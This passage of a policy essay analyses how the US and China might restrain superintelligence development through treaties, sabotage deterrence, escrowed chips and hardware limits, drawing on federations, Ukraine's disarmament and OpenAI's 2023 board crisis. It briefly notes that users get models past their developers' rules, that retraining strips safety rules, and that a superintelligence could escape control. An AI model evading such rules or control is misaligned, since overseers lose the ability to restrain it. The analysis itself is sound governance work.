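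That research is much harder to verify than chips. The draft suggests placing American and Chinese auditors in high-risk organisations, tracking where former AI researchers work, and interviewing them. It estimates that about 5,000 people do technical work at the leading companies, which is few enough to track. But the researcher's own government may supervise the interview, and a Chinese engineer is unlikely to tell American inspectors about a secret state project with a Chinese official in the room. Whistleblowers would probably reveal more, because the draft promises asylum to them and their families.

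Another weakness is that the most sensitive sites, such as military and intelligence data centres, might get less physical inspection and more automated monitoring. Neither government would sign without such an exception, yet a forbidden project would be easiest to hide there. The draft also assumes that existing models cannot do much AI research. That was reasonable in mid-2025, but by late 2026 leading laboratories were using AI agents for much of their research. Inspectors would now have to monitor what permitted models were doing, as well as check whether anyone was training new ones.

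### When the accused is also a judge

An executive council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its only initial members. The council would appoint the head of the technical body, set the budget and rule on disputes. Both members would have to agree to any new decision, and either could veto what the technical body did.

| Decision | Who must agree | If the two countries disagree |
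|---|---|---|
| Approve a medium-sized training run | Both inspectors | The run does not start |
| Raise the training limits | Both countries | The old limits stay |
| Keep an emergency tightening beyond 30 days | Both countries | The old limits return |
| Inspect a suspicious site at short notice | Both countries | No inspection |
| Find a member in violation | Both countries | No finding |
| Attack a forbidden project | The attacker alone | The attack can go ahead |

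A veto for each side suits a ban better than it would suit a joint laboratory, because the ban stays in place if the council does nothing. But if efficiency kept improving despite the research restrictions, the limits would have to be lowered, and either country could veto that. A long deadlock would then gradually weaken the ban without anyone voting to relax it.

The rule on inspections is a more serious problem. Scher and colleagues borrow the challenge inspection from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets one member demand to see a suspicious site in another. The Convention's inspections go ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council vote to stop them, but the draft requires both the United States and China to agree to each inspection, so either could refuse an inspection of its own data centre. The two would also have to agree before the draft's council could order a violator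 to give up chips or call for sanctions.

Enforcement between them would therefore fall to whichever country felt threatened. Any member with "credible evidence" of a forbidden project could act alone, normally starting with sanctions but going as far as cyberattacks or air strikes. The others would promise not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression. Neither China nor the United States could believably promise not to retaliate if the other's missiles hit one of its data centres. The council would review the attack afterwards, but the attacker could veto any finding against itself.

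The draft is close to an alliance for the United States and China, but for the other members it would be a highly centralised union under the same council. They would have no vote on the council, and an amendment would bind them as soon as the United States and China agreed to it. The two countries could also jointly inspect them, confiscate their chips and recommend an attack.

A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice. During that year, it would have to disable its large groups of chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment, or move them to sites the council approved. It would still face attack if it later pursued superintelligence. On paper, these terms make leaving very difficult, but a government that had decided to race would keep its chips, and the other side would have to decide whether to bomb them.

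Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, including switches with which each country could permanently disable the other's chips. These would work like an exchange of hostages, since neither country could use its switch without expecting the other to respond. But a country planning to leave could first secretly disconnect the switch on its own territory. The paper also suggests placing key data centres in third countries, which would be harder to undo in secret.

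The United States and the Soviet Union also made arms treaties with no higher authority to settle disputes, and some worked well for years. After signing the INF treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 1987, they destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and stationed inspectors outside each other's former missile plants. In 2014, the United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden missile. Russia denied it and made counter-accusations, a joint commission failed to settle the matter, and the United States withdrew in 2019. Inspections had helped while both sides wanted the treaty, but the treaty provided no way to resolve a serious accusation once they disagreed about the facts. That dispute went unresolved for five years, and one about a secret AI project might have to be settled in weeks.

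### Unions with two main communities

Political unions of two members have a mixed record. *When Have Dyadic Federations Succeeded and When Have They Failed?* (Niessen, Reuchamps and colleagues, 2020) compares democratic states with two dominant communities and some form of federal power-sharing. Of its 16 cases, five broke up: Cyprus, Czechoslovakia, Malaysia with Singapore, Senegambia (a confederation of Senegal and the Gambia), and Serbia and Montenegro. The survivors include Belgium, Canada and Northern Ireland.

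The researchers used qualitative comparative analysis, scoring each case on several conditions, such as whether a clear border could separate the communities, and looking for combinations that regularly occurred with survival or break-up. They found that break-up was likely if the communities lived in separable territories and had unequal wealth, and the union had neither national parties nor an electoral system that gave parties seats in proportion to their votes. Where the communities were intermingled, either national parties or a proportional system helped the union survive.

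These findings are tentative. The analysis uses six conditions, which allow 64 combinations, but its 16 cases cover only a few of them. The researchers had to make assumptions about some of the rest.

They also report that failed unions tended to fail early, while those that survived their early years usually lasted. This partly reflects their decision to count only democratic years. Czechoslovakia dated from 1918, but it counts as a young union because communist rule ended only in 1989. They say the result also holds when they use longer periods.

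### Singapore and Czechoslovakia

Singapore joined the new Federation of Malaysia in September 1963. Its mostly Chinese population made ethnic Chinese about as numerous as Malays in the federation, which worried the Malay leaders of the federal government. Singapore accepted 15 of the 159 seats in the federal parliament, fewer than its population would have justified, in return for control over its own education and labour policies.

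Each side soon began competing for votes in the other's territory. Singapore's ruling party ran candidates on the mainland in 1964 and campaigned for equal treatment of all races, which federal leaders saw as an attack on the special rights of Malays. The two governments also quarrelled over taxes and a promised common market. Riots in Singapore that year killed 36 people. The federal prime minister, Tunku Abdul Rahman, decided that he had to either suppress Singapore's government or let the island go, and in August 1965 parliament voted for separation by 126 to 0.

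In Malaysia, the attempt to build a party that sought votes on both sides of the divide made things worse, even though such parties are supposed to hold a federation together. The existing leaders regarded the attempt as an invasion. The outcome was still peaceful, helped by a sea border.

Czechoslovakia had been a federation of two republics since 1969. Important laws needed the support of three-fifths of the Czech members and three-fifths of the Slovak members in one chamber of parliament, so 31 members from either side could block them. This hardly mattered while the Communist Party made the decisions. After 1989 it became a real veto, and the two sides disagreed on matters ranging from the division of powers to whether the country's name should have a hyphen.

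In June 1992 Václav Klaus's party won in the Czech lands and Vladimír Mečiar's won in Slovakia. Klaus wanted rapid market reform under a strong federal government. Mečiar wanted a much looser union. He also wanted slower reform, because Slovakia was poorer and had higher unemployment. In July Slovak members of the federal parliament blocked the re-election of President Václav Havel. The two leaders then negotiated a separation without a referendum, although polls suggested that most people in both republics opposed separating, and Czechoslovakia ceased to exist at the end of the year. Buildings and other fixed property went to the republic where they stood, and the republics divided most other assets two to one, in line with population. They planned to keep a common currency for at least six months but gave it up in less than six weeks.

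### Why two members get stuck

In *Comparing Federal Systems* (2008), the political scientist Ronald Watts lists two-unit federations among the "pathologies" of federalism. He explains that insisting on equality between the two units tends to produce deadlock, because they cannot form shifting coalitions as the members of a larger federation can.

Suppose the United States, China and India settle three questions about AI inspections by majority vote, and a different country is outvoted each time. Each country wins twice and loses once. Without India, every disagreement between the United States and China is a tie. Giving one of them a casting vote would break the tie, but the other would lose every dispute. Montenegro could have been in that position in its union with Serbia, which had 92% of the population, if a majority of the population had decided every question.

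Two members can still trade concessions. China might accept more inspections in return for looser limits on medical AI. Such trades work when each side cares more about a different issue, but they are hard between rivals who each regard the other's gain as their own loss. A two-member union also has no third member with an equal stake who can suggest a compromise or confirm that one side has kept its word.

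*Intergovernmental relations in Belgium* shows that deadlock need not end in separation. It describes Belgium as a "conflict-enhancing" federation whose communities live side by side in isolation, but also points to power-sharing, international obligations and health crises as counterweights. Separation was easier for Czech and Slovak leaders because each republic already had its own government and neither disputed the border between them.

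The United States and China would have most of the features of the two-member unions that failed. Their territories are separate, no party competes for votes in both, and their shares of AI chips are very unequal. But the draft agreement covers only one technology, whereas Czechs and Slovaks were running a country together and had to agree on taxes, banks and a president. The United States and China would also be agreeing to refrain from doing something, which requires fewer joint decisions than governing does.

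In other ways, an agreement between rivals is more fragile than a shared state. It would have no common army, courts or citizens, and each side would begin with a complete government and nuclear weapons. Czechs and Slovaks soon became friendly neighbours after Czechoslovakia split, but if an agreement failed, the United States and China would go back to racing, possibly after years of secret preparation.

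### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists think the two countries could restrain each other without a joint body. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang argue that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence. The rival could use the system to dominate everyone else, or it could lose control of it, and then everyone might die. Other states would therefore sabotage the project, and the threat of sabotage would discourage anyone from starting it. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War principle that neither superpower would launch a nuclear attack it could not survive.

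*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes the means as cyberattacks on data centres, or even physical strikes on them and their power supplies. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that a country might secretly corrupt a rival's model, and that the threat alone might lead countries to police themselves. These measures are close to the draft agreement's last resort, but the agreement also includes a register of chips, an agreed limit and a promise not to retaliate.

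The same paper says that stability would require each side to be sufficiently able to observe and sabotage the other's projects. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that the proposal understates how hard it is to observe a rival's progress. A satellite can find a large data centre, but it can't show that engineers inside have discovered a training method that needs a tenth of the chips.

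False alarms could be as dangerous as missed projects. Suppose a rival makes a serious bid for superintelligence in one year out of 20, and intelligence analysts detect 80% of real bids but also raise an alarm in 10% of the years without one. About 70% of their alarms would then be false. A government that attacked after every alarm would mostly hit ordinary projects, but waiting for certainty might mean acting too late to stop a real bid.

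It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. A missile launch is a distinct event, but AI improves in small steps, and the same data centre can serve customers in the morning and train a new model at night. If China threatened to act against any "bid for dominance", American officials could honestly believe that each new model fell short of that. A fixed limit, such as 10²⁴ operations, is crude, but both sides would know what it was.

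*Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that this kind of deterrence works only if the main decision-makers already believe in it. An American president who thought superintelligence was a fantasy, or that China would never attack, would not be deterred. The paper also predicts that any such regime will be temporary, because better chips and algorithms will keep making projects smaller and harder to stop.

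Past sabotage offers limited reassurance. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* cites Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and later cyberattacks on the Iranian and North Korean programmes. Germany and Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with, and the reported American cyberattack on North Korea failed. The attack on Iran, discovered in 2010, destroyed many centrifuges but did not end the programme, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Sabotage delayed a much weaker country's programme, but nobody knows how the United States or China would respond to an attack on its most valuable companies.

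In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) examine the proposal critically. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published in AI Frontiers, defends it. The article quotes Rehman and colleagues as calling threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive" and replies that the real coercion is the attempt to dominate everyone with superintelligence. This reply is persuasive if the target is making such an attempt, but not if a rival has mistaken the target's commercial model for one. *Against racing to AGI* accepts that deterrence risks escalation but argues that an unrestrained race does too, so the comparison depends on how often each would lead to an attack.

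Another problem is that deterrence by sabotage works only while data centres are vulnerable, and every government has good reasons to protect them from criminals and spies. If one country defended its data centres much better than the other, it could sabotage the other's without fear of a similar response. A stable arrangement might require both countries to leave their data centres exposed on purpose, which a government would find hard to explain to the companies that paid for them.

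Two proposals connected with RAND take the opposite approach. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, would make the American AI industry better able to withstand an attack, much as nuclear forces that could survive a first strike made the Cold War more stable. If sabotage achieved little, there would be less reason to try it. But resilience does not stop anyone from building superintelligence, so it would reassure a rival only if that rival could survive coming second. A country that expected to become powerless might still attack before its position got worse.

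### What more members would change

The draft lets the executive council admit more countries but keeps the rule that every member must agree. A third member could mediate, but it could not break a tie and would add a third veto. To benefit from a larger council, the United States and China would have to accept being outvoted on some questions. They might begin by letting an inspection go ahead unless most of the council objected, and by giving the accused country no vote on it.

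The United States and China would find it hard to agree on the other members. If the United States proposed Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, China would expect to lose every important vote four to one. Adding members does not help much if they form two opposing blocs. Malaysia had 14 states when Singapore left, and Belgium's several regional and community governments are still mostly divided between French and Dutch speakers.

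The United States and Iran dealt with a similar problem after the hostage crisis by setting up a tribunal in The Hague in 1981 to settle financial claims. Each country appoints three of its nine judges, and those six choose the other three. If they can't agree, an outside official chooses. The tribunal has decided thousands of claims even though the two governments have no diplomatic relations, and it paid successful American claimants from an account of Iranian money held in the Netherlands. The same method of choosing judges could work for deciding whether the United States or China had hidden a data centre, though a lead in AI is much harder to hand over than money.

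Deterrence by sabotage would probably be less stable if more countries were capable of it. If only the United States and China could cripple a large training run, the victim could probably tell who was responsible. With five capable states, one could attack and let another take the blame, and the victim might retaliate against the wrong country.

A treaty could reduce that danger by having outside judges examine the evidence before anyone acted. The judges could not force the United States or China to close a data centre. But neither country could veto a public ruling, which would give chip-equipment suppliers such as the Netherlands and Japan a common signal to stop deliveries.

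## Promises by the stronger side: Ukraine's nuclear weapons and a country ahead in AI

A country that needs Dutch or Japanese chip equipment has a reason to respect a ruling against it. If it expects AI to end that need, other countries may have reason to act against it while they can, even if it sincerely promises not to abuse its strength. The slave states gave little weight to Lincoln's promises in 1860, partly because people other than Lincoln would later decide whether to keep them.

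### When no promise is large enough

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, the political scientist Powell (2006) works out when such promises fail. In his model, two countries are dividing a stream of benefits, such as the income from disputed land, and one is about to become stronger. If the whole stream is worth 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, this year's benefits are worth 0.1 and those of all later years together are worth 0.9.

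If the declining country fights now, it wins half of everything on average but loses 0.1 in the fighting, which leaves it 0.4. The rising country must offer at least that much to prevent a war. It can hand over all of this year's benefits, worth 0.1, and promise a share of later ones. But once it is stronger, it will have no reason to give more than the other could then get by fighting. Suppose the average share that the declining country could win falls to 0.1 next year. After the same loss of 0.1, fighting would bring it nothing, so the most the rising country can credibly offer today is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1. That is less than 0.4, so the declining country attacks, even though a peaceful split could leave both better off.

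If the winning share drops only to 0.45, fighting next year would be worth 0.35. The rising country can credibly offer 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.35 = 0.415, and the other country accepts. War follows if the winning share falls below about 0.43, so a drop of seven percentage points is enough to cause one.

In this version, which follows Powell's *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, the rising country makes all the offers. If the declining country could instead claim everything that both sides save by avoiding a later war, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, the best credible promise in the first case would rise to 0.28, which is still less than 0.4. With these numbers, war is unavoidable if the winning share drops below about 0.23. Between 0.23 and 0.43, the outcome depends on which side can bargain harder.

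The speed of the change matters as well as its size. If the declining country's chance of winning went from 50% to 44%, 37%, 29%, 20% and 10% in successive years, the rising country could concede enough each year to prevent a war. Even without a war, the declining country would end up with almost nothing.

In this model, anything that lets the rising country hand over more at the start, such as a loan or aid from a third country, would help prevent the war. Better information would not, because both countries already know the odds. Powell points out that Britain became more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as it became more certain of what Hitler wanted.

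Powell shows that the same mechanism applies when a concession changes the balance of power. A country that gives up something of military value has less to bargain with in the next round, and both sides can foresee this. Ukraine made such a concession in the 1990s.

### Guarding weapons without being able to fire them

When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal was on Ukrainian soil. Budjeryn (2022), in *Non-Proliferation and State Succession*, counts 176 intercontinental missiles with 1,240 warheads, 44 bombers with about 600 nuclear cruise missiles, and some 2,600 shorter-range tactical weapons. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Arsenal and Missile Types* gives 2,650 to 4,200 tactical weapons.

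Ukraine gained custody of the long-range weapons, meaning its personnel held and guarded them, but not operational control, the ability to fire them. Only the Russian president had the briefcase and code that could authorise a launch. The command system ran through long underground cables to Moscow and was hard to divide along the new borders.

Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, had a hotline for consultations and shared a spoken code with General Volodymyr Mikhtyuk, who commanded the missile army in Ukraine. Mikhtyuk was not supposed to carry out a Russian launch order without that code. Kravchuk also wanted a "blocking button" that would physically stop a launch, but the head of a Ukrainian firm that designed missile guidance systems told him nobody could add one without Russia's agreement. Kravchuk's veto therefore depended on one general's loyalty, and the top missile commanders did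 not swear an oath to Ukraine until early 1994.

Even specialists have had trouble establishing who held which parts of the arsenal. In *Disintegration of the USSR and the Fate of the Soviet Nuclear Arsenal* (Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues, 2025), Steven Pifer, who helped negotiate for the United States, disputes Budjeryn's earlier statement that Moscow had kept the central warhead stores. Retired Russian officers had told Pifer that only Ukrainians guarded the stores. Budjeryn accepts the correction, citing a former missile commander's memoir.

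The tactical weapons might have been the easiest for Ukraine to use, because some may have lacked permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use. They were also the first to leave the country. Kravchuk halted the transfers to Russia in February 1992, but they resumed in April and were finished within weeks. Part of Ukraine's military still answered to Moscow at the time. According to an account in RFE/RL, officers sent weapons away because their commanders told them that Ukraine's leaders had agreed.

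### What operational control would have required

Ukraine would have had to break or replace the launch codes. Time reported during the dispute that senior Russian officers expected this to take six months to a year and believed Ukraine was already trying. Budjeryn finds little sign that Ukraine had a serious plan for a lasting deterrent.

Keeping the weapons working would have taken much longer. Warheads need regular servicing and eventually have to be replaced, and Ukraine could neither enrich uranium nor separate plutonium. It did have excellent missile engineers, whose factories had produced about 70% of the Soviet Union's land-based strategic missiles. War on the Rocks argues that this expertise, more than the weapons themselves, was Ukraine's opportunity and would have let it take direct control of part of the arsenal. The Kyiv Independent cites a 1990s estimate that Ukraine could have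 restored its nuclear capability in five to seven years.

One estimate is for a few warheads that might work after a year, which could have made Russia cautious. The other is for a force that Ukraine could maintain for decades, which was a much larger project. In the Arms Control Association's *When Ukraine Traded Nuclear Weapons for Security Assurances*, Budjeryn says that Ukraine could have gained control of the weapons with some effort but still could not have deterred Russia, because of the missiles' ranges. The Soviet Union had built them to reach the United States.

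On Powell's argument, trying to break the codes would also have given Russia a reason to attack before Ukraine succeeded, because success would have shifted power in Ukraine's favour. When Kravchuk halted the transfer of tactical weapons in 1992, Russian officials had already warned that the remaining weapons might have to be destroyed where they were.

### The bargain of 1994

Ukraine's parliament asked for money, help with dismantling the missiles, and security guarantees in return for giving up the weapons. Under an agreement in January 1994, Russia would supply fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations in return for the uranium in the warheads, and the United States would pay to destroy missiles, silos and bombers. The last strategic warheads left Ukraine in 1996.

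In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders, and not to use force against it. They also promised not to use economic pressure to make Ukraine give up its sovereign rights. According to the text reproduced in *Ukraine and weapons of mass destruction*, they committed to seek immediate action by the United Nations Security Council if Ukraine suffers or faces aggression "in which nuclear weapons are used".

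A conventional invasion would not trigger this duty, and Russia could veto any action by the Security Council. The memorandum also set no penalty for violations. Ukraine had wanted guarantees, which might have obliged the United States to defend it, but by the end of 1992 it was clear that Washington would offer only assurances.

Russia seized Crimea and backed fighting in eastern Ukraine in 2014, then launched a full-scale invasion in February 2022. The United States and its allies sent weapons and imposed sanctions, but the American government said from the start that it would not send troops. One contributor to the discussion by Pifer and colleagues calls the memorandum "a profoundly useless document".

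The rest of the bargain held up better than the promise about Ukraine's borders. Ukraine received fuel and American money while it was giving up the weapons, and it could use both whatever Russia did later. The promise about borders had to hold for decades after the weapons were gone, when Ukraine no longer had anything to withhold if Russia broke it.

Kazakhstan also gave up more than a thousand missile warheads. It had asked Washington for stronger guarantees but got the standard ones. Russia has not invaded Kazakhstan, so weak assurances do not always lead to war, but they did little to protect Ukraine.

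### Did Ukraine give up a usable deterrent?

Yuri Kostenko, a former minister who led the parliamentary opposition to rapid disarmament, regards Ukraine's disarmament as a fatal mistake. He argued at the time that even weapons Ukraine could not fire made its territory safer. His argument has some merit, because a Russian government planning an invasion could not have ruled out that Ukraine had got some of them working.

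The Lugar Center's *The Role of Nuclear Weapons During the Crisis in Ukraine* argues that the weapons probably would not have deterred Russia in Crimea in 2014, and that far worse things would have happened earlier if Ukraine had kept them. Pifer adds that Ukraine, then in a deep recession, would have lost American and European aid, support for loans from the International Monetary Fund, and its new partnership with NATO. He thinks the outcome might have been different if leaders in Kyiv had seriously expected a Russian invasion, but few did. General Volodymyr Tolubko, the most outspoken advocate of keeping a nuclear force, wanted to operate it jointly with Russia to deter the United States.

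On balance, Ukraine gave up the option of building a deterrent, which would have been very expensive and somewhat risky, rather than a deterrent that was ready to use. That option was still valuable, which is why Washington and Moscow paid for it. The more convincing criticism of the deal is that a large part of what Ukraine received in return was a promise with no penalty for breaking it.

A country that hosts an AI data centre without the keys to the weights would have the same limited custody. If the host started trying to break the encryption, the leading country would have a reason to move the model elsewhere or take over the site. Even if the host succeeded, the stolen model might be out of date before anyone could use it.

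### Four ways to pay for trust

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask whether the United States could make a more credible promise than the one Russia made in Budapest. They imagine that AI gives the United States a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the power to get its way against every other country indefinitely. It would promise never to use that power to threaten another country's survival. They think such an advantage may be impossible. But fear of it could still lead a rival to start a preventive war, even at the risk of nuclear war, so the United States would make the promise for its own safety.

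A costly signal can make a promise more believable, either by revealing the sender's intentions or by changing what the sender will later want to do. Patell and Guest consider four kinds of signal.

| Signal | When the sender pays | Does keeping the promise reduce the cost? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks the promise | Making a public vow |
| Sunk cost | Now | No | Building a base abroad |
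| Instalment cost | Later | No | Maintaining the base |
| Reducible cost | Now | Yes, it gets something back | Putting assets in escrow |

Sunk costs fail to show that a government means well, because an aggressive government would pay them more willingly than a restrained one. Suppose a preventive war would cost the United States 10 units, and the American government could avoid it by publicly burning money to show good intentions. A restrained government would not want to dominate its rivals, so it would burn up to 10 units to avoid the war. An aggressive government that valued dominating them at 50 would burn up to 60, because it would avoid the war and dominate its rivals afterwards. The aggressive government would therefore match any amount that the restrained one would burn. Instalment costs have the same weakness.

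If the penalty for breaking the promise were above 50, even the aggressive government would keep its word, so rivals would not need to know which kind of government they faced. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained by it. Foreign governments normally punish a breach by refusing to cooperate in future, but a country with overwhelming power might not need their cooperation.

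Intentions can also change. Boris Yeltsin signed the Budapest Memorandum for Russia, and Vladimir Putin broke it 20 years later. If being dominated would be five times as bad for a rival as fighting a preventive war, the rival would hold back only while it thought the chance of American aggression was below 20%. If every presidential election had a one in ten chance of producing an aggressive government, the chance that at least one had done so would be 19% after two elections and 27% after three.

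Patell and Guest suggest giving Congress more control, so that one person's change of mind would matter less. Under current law, a president can sometimes report a covert operation to only eight members of Congress. A 2014 war powers bill, which never passed, applied only to combat that involved members of the armed forces and was likely to last more than a week. An attack by AI systems might involve no soldiers and end within hours, so a new law would need a wider definition of combat.

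### Chips as a deposit

In escrow, a third party holds an asset and returns it only if the owner keeps a promise. Choosing when to return it is a problem, because if the United States got its deposit back on a fixed date, an aggressive government could wait until the next day to break the promise.

Patell and Guest's best answer is to put something in escrow that its owner can still benefit from. The United States could keep a large number of AI chips in a country where it has little control and use them over the internet. If it attacked someone, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Custody would be enough, because the host could punish the United States without running American models. Custody was less useful to Ukraine, because nuclear weapons deter an attack only if their holder can fire them.

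The right size for the deposit is harder to determine. Chips worth $500 billion would be an enormous deposit today, but if AI made the American economy ten times larger, losing them would hurt about a tenth as much. The United States could add more as its economy grew. Patell and Guest also mention using things that AI could not make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. But a president willing to risk a war for world domination would probably also risk losing the original Declaration of Independence.

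A country with new weapons might also take the deposited chips back by force. It would have to attack its rival and the host at the same time, since the host could destroy the chips as soon as war began. That is harder than attacking the rival alone, though perhaps not for a country strong enough to dominate the world.

Choosing a host would be difficult too. China would not trust Britain to destroy American chips, and the United States would not send them to China. A neutral host would need enough electricity for a very large data centre and would have to be willing to anger the world's strongest country.

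### Rules inside the models and the chips

AI developers already write model specifications, documents that set out how a model should behave. Patell and Guest suggest adding a rule that the model must respect other countries' sovereignty. A government that wanted its AI systems to help overthrow a rival would then have to remove the rule or get around it. Outside auditors could check for changes, and a law could require a public process before any change.

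This would be a useful signal but a weak barrier. Training does not reliably make models follow their specifications, and users often get them to do what their developers have forbidden. Anyone with a model's weights can also cheaply retrain it to drop a rule. A rival would want proof that the model it had inspected was the one in use and that there was no secret model without the rule.

Limits built into the hardware would be harder to remove. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees are a proposed system of secure components in or around AI chips that would allow only computations that meet agreed rules. They could, for example, stop a training run that would give a model dangerous military abilities. The technology may still need several years of work.

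*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* distinguishes two possible uses of the chips. They could enforce a balance of power, so that no major country gained much of an advantage over the others from developing AI. Or they could let one country move ahead but stop its AI systems from threatening other countries' sovereignty, particularly by undermining their nuclear deterrents. The United States would probably find the second use easier to accept. In Powell's model, however, the first is the real solution, because it prevents the power shift and so removes the need for a promise that the shift would make unbelievable.

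### Removing the option altogether

Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for a step that would make it impossible, or nearly impossible, for the United States to threaten another country's survival. If rivals were certain the guarantee worked, they would not need to trust any future president. The United States might guarantee that its AI systems lacked the abilities needed for such a threat, or that the systems would refuse to use those abilities whatever their operators ordered.

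Neither is possible at present. An AI system that cannot design weapons may still be very good at chemistry or engineering, and people could turn its discoveries into weapons. Banning all such research would give up many of the benefits of AI. The guarantee would also have to cover every later system, since today's models help build their successors. Developers could make a model refuse to help build any successor without the same restriction, but then they could not change the rule, even if they discovered it was a mistake.

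They also discuss two ways to limit how weapons can be used. An active shield, an idea from the engineer Eric Drexler, is a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. It would reassure rivals only if such weapons made up much of the American arsenal and neither side could fool the sensors into reporting an attack or missing one. A simpler version might disable a missile if it entered a particular country's airspace.

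The other mechanism would automatically damage something valuable, such as the power supply of military data centres, if the United States struck first. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran contained a partial precedent. Any participant could report a serious breach, and United Nations sanctions would then return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, and the sanctions formally returned that September. But governments still had to enforce them, and Russia and China refused to recognise them. An automatic switch could avoid that difficulty, but a false alarm would also trigger the damage.

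### Why doubt makes reassurance easier

These measures look inadequate if everyone is sure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and will want to use it against other countries. Patell and Guest think real governments would be much less certain. Governments might doubt that AI can provide such an advantage, that the United States will get it, or that Americans would use it to destroy them.

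Take the rival that will attack if it puts the chance of being dominated above 20%. If it is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage, it will hold back only if it puts the chance that an American government would misuse that advantage below 20%. But if it sees a 60% chance that the advantage is possible and a 70% chance that the United States would get it, it can tolerate almost a 48% chance of misuse. Modest steps that would fail if the advantage were certain, such as a public promise combined with new powers for Congress, might then be enough.

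The promise may not have to last forever either, because a rival that expects to catch up in five years needs protection only until then. If the United States had to leave a large deposit in escrow for those five years, the rival could use the time to negotiate or improve its own systems.

But doubt about whether AI can give a country a decisive advantage only reduces the reassurance its rivals need, without making any guarantee stronger, and that doubt may disappear. Each major advance in AI gives other governments more reason to believe such an advantage is possible, so the United States would have to offer stronger guarantees just as it had less to fear from refusing. Doubt can also produce exaggerated fears. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated AlphaGo, a Go-playing program made by the private company DeepMind, as evidence of American state power.

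### What would still bind a country that had pulled ahead

A public promise would lose most of its force, because a dominant country would have little to fear from foreigners if it broke its word. A rule in a model specification would last only until somebody retrained the model. Domestic law might hold up better, because a US lead over China would not automatically give the president more power than Congress. But the law would protect foreigners only if Congress wanted it to, and perhaps not even then if the president no longer needed many people's cooperation.

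Chips abroad would work as a safeguard as long as the United States needed them and could not safely take them back. Hardware limits would work until American companies had built enough chips without them. If inspectors watched the factories, other countries would learn about the new chips before the United States could use them, and might have a year or more to respond. Both measures can therefore make a power shift slower and more visible, even if they cannot prevent it. In Powell's model, that can be enough to keep the peace.

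The weaker side depends least on the stronger side's goodwill when it relies on assets it already controls. China's own nuclear weapons would still deter an attack unless AI made it possible to find and destroy them or to stop them in flight. For a smaller partner in a joint AI project, the equivalent would be chips, staff and a tested copy of the model's weights kept in its own country.

The weaker countries would have to get such protection early, just as Ukraine could bargain over its warheads only while they were still in the country. The United States might even want to offer this protection, since it would be most at risk of a preventive attack before its lead was secure.

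## Shared control inside AI companies: OpenAI and Anthropic

No country has yet accepted a binding limit on its own use of frontier AI, but OpenAI and Anthropic have each formally limited who controls theirs by giving legal power to people who were supposed to put the company's mission ahead of profit. At OpenAI, those people used their power against the chief executive in November 2023, and most of them lost their seats within five days.

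### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. The nonprofit's board kept control of the subsidiary. The directors chose their own successors and could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology did not cover AGI, and the directors would decide when OpenAI had achieved it. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion by 2023 but had no seat on the board.

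On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them and gave no details. Early on Monday, Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to lead a new AI research team. In an open letter, OpenAI's employees then threatened to follow them unless the board resigned. According to the letter, Microsoft had promised a job to everyone who wanted one. Microsoft soon offered to match their pay. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed the letter, including Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal.

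Late on Tuesday the board agreed to take Altman back, and three of those four directors left the board. A law firm that reviewed the events for the new board concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its discretion in firing Altman, but that his conduct had not required it. The firm attributed the firing to a loss of trust, not to worries about the safety of OpenAI's products. In other accounts, safety concerns played a larger part.

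### Why the right to dismiss was not enough

The board firmly controlled only decisions, one of the four things a union can share. Microsoft's data centres trained and ran the models, and its licence let it keep using the existing technology. The staff knew how to build the next model. If the directors had refused to give way, they would have kept a company with few engineers, whose supplier was hiring the ones who left.

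According to the employees' letter, the directors had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". But the work would have continued at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no authority.

Microsoft's offer meant that employees would lose almost nothing by leaving, while staying had become expensive. Investors had been about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. An engineer who left alone would have achieved little, but once 600 colleagues had signed the letter, anyone who stayed could expect to own part of a company with few employees left. The letter gave the staff a shared signal for acting together, which the members of the Delian League never had.

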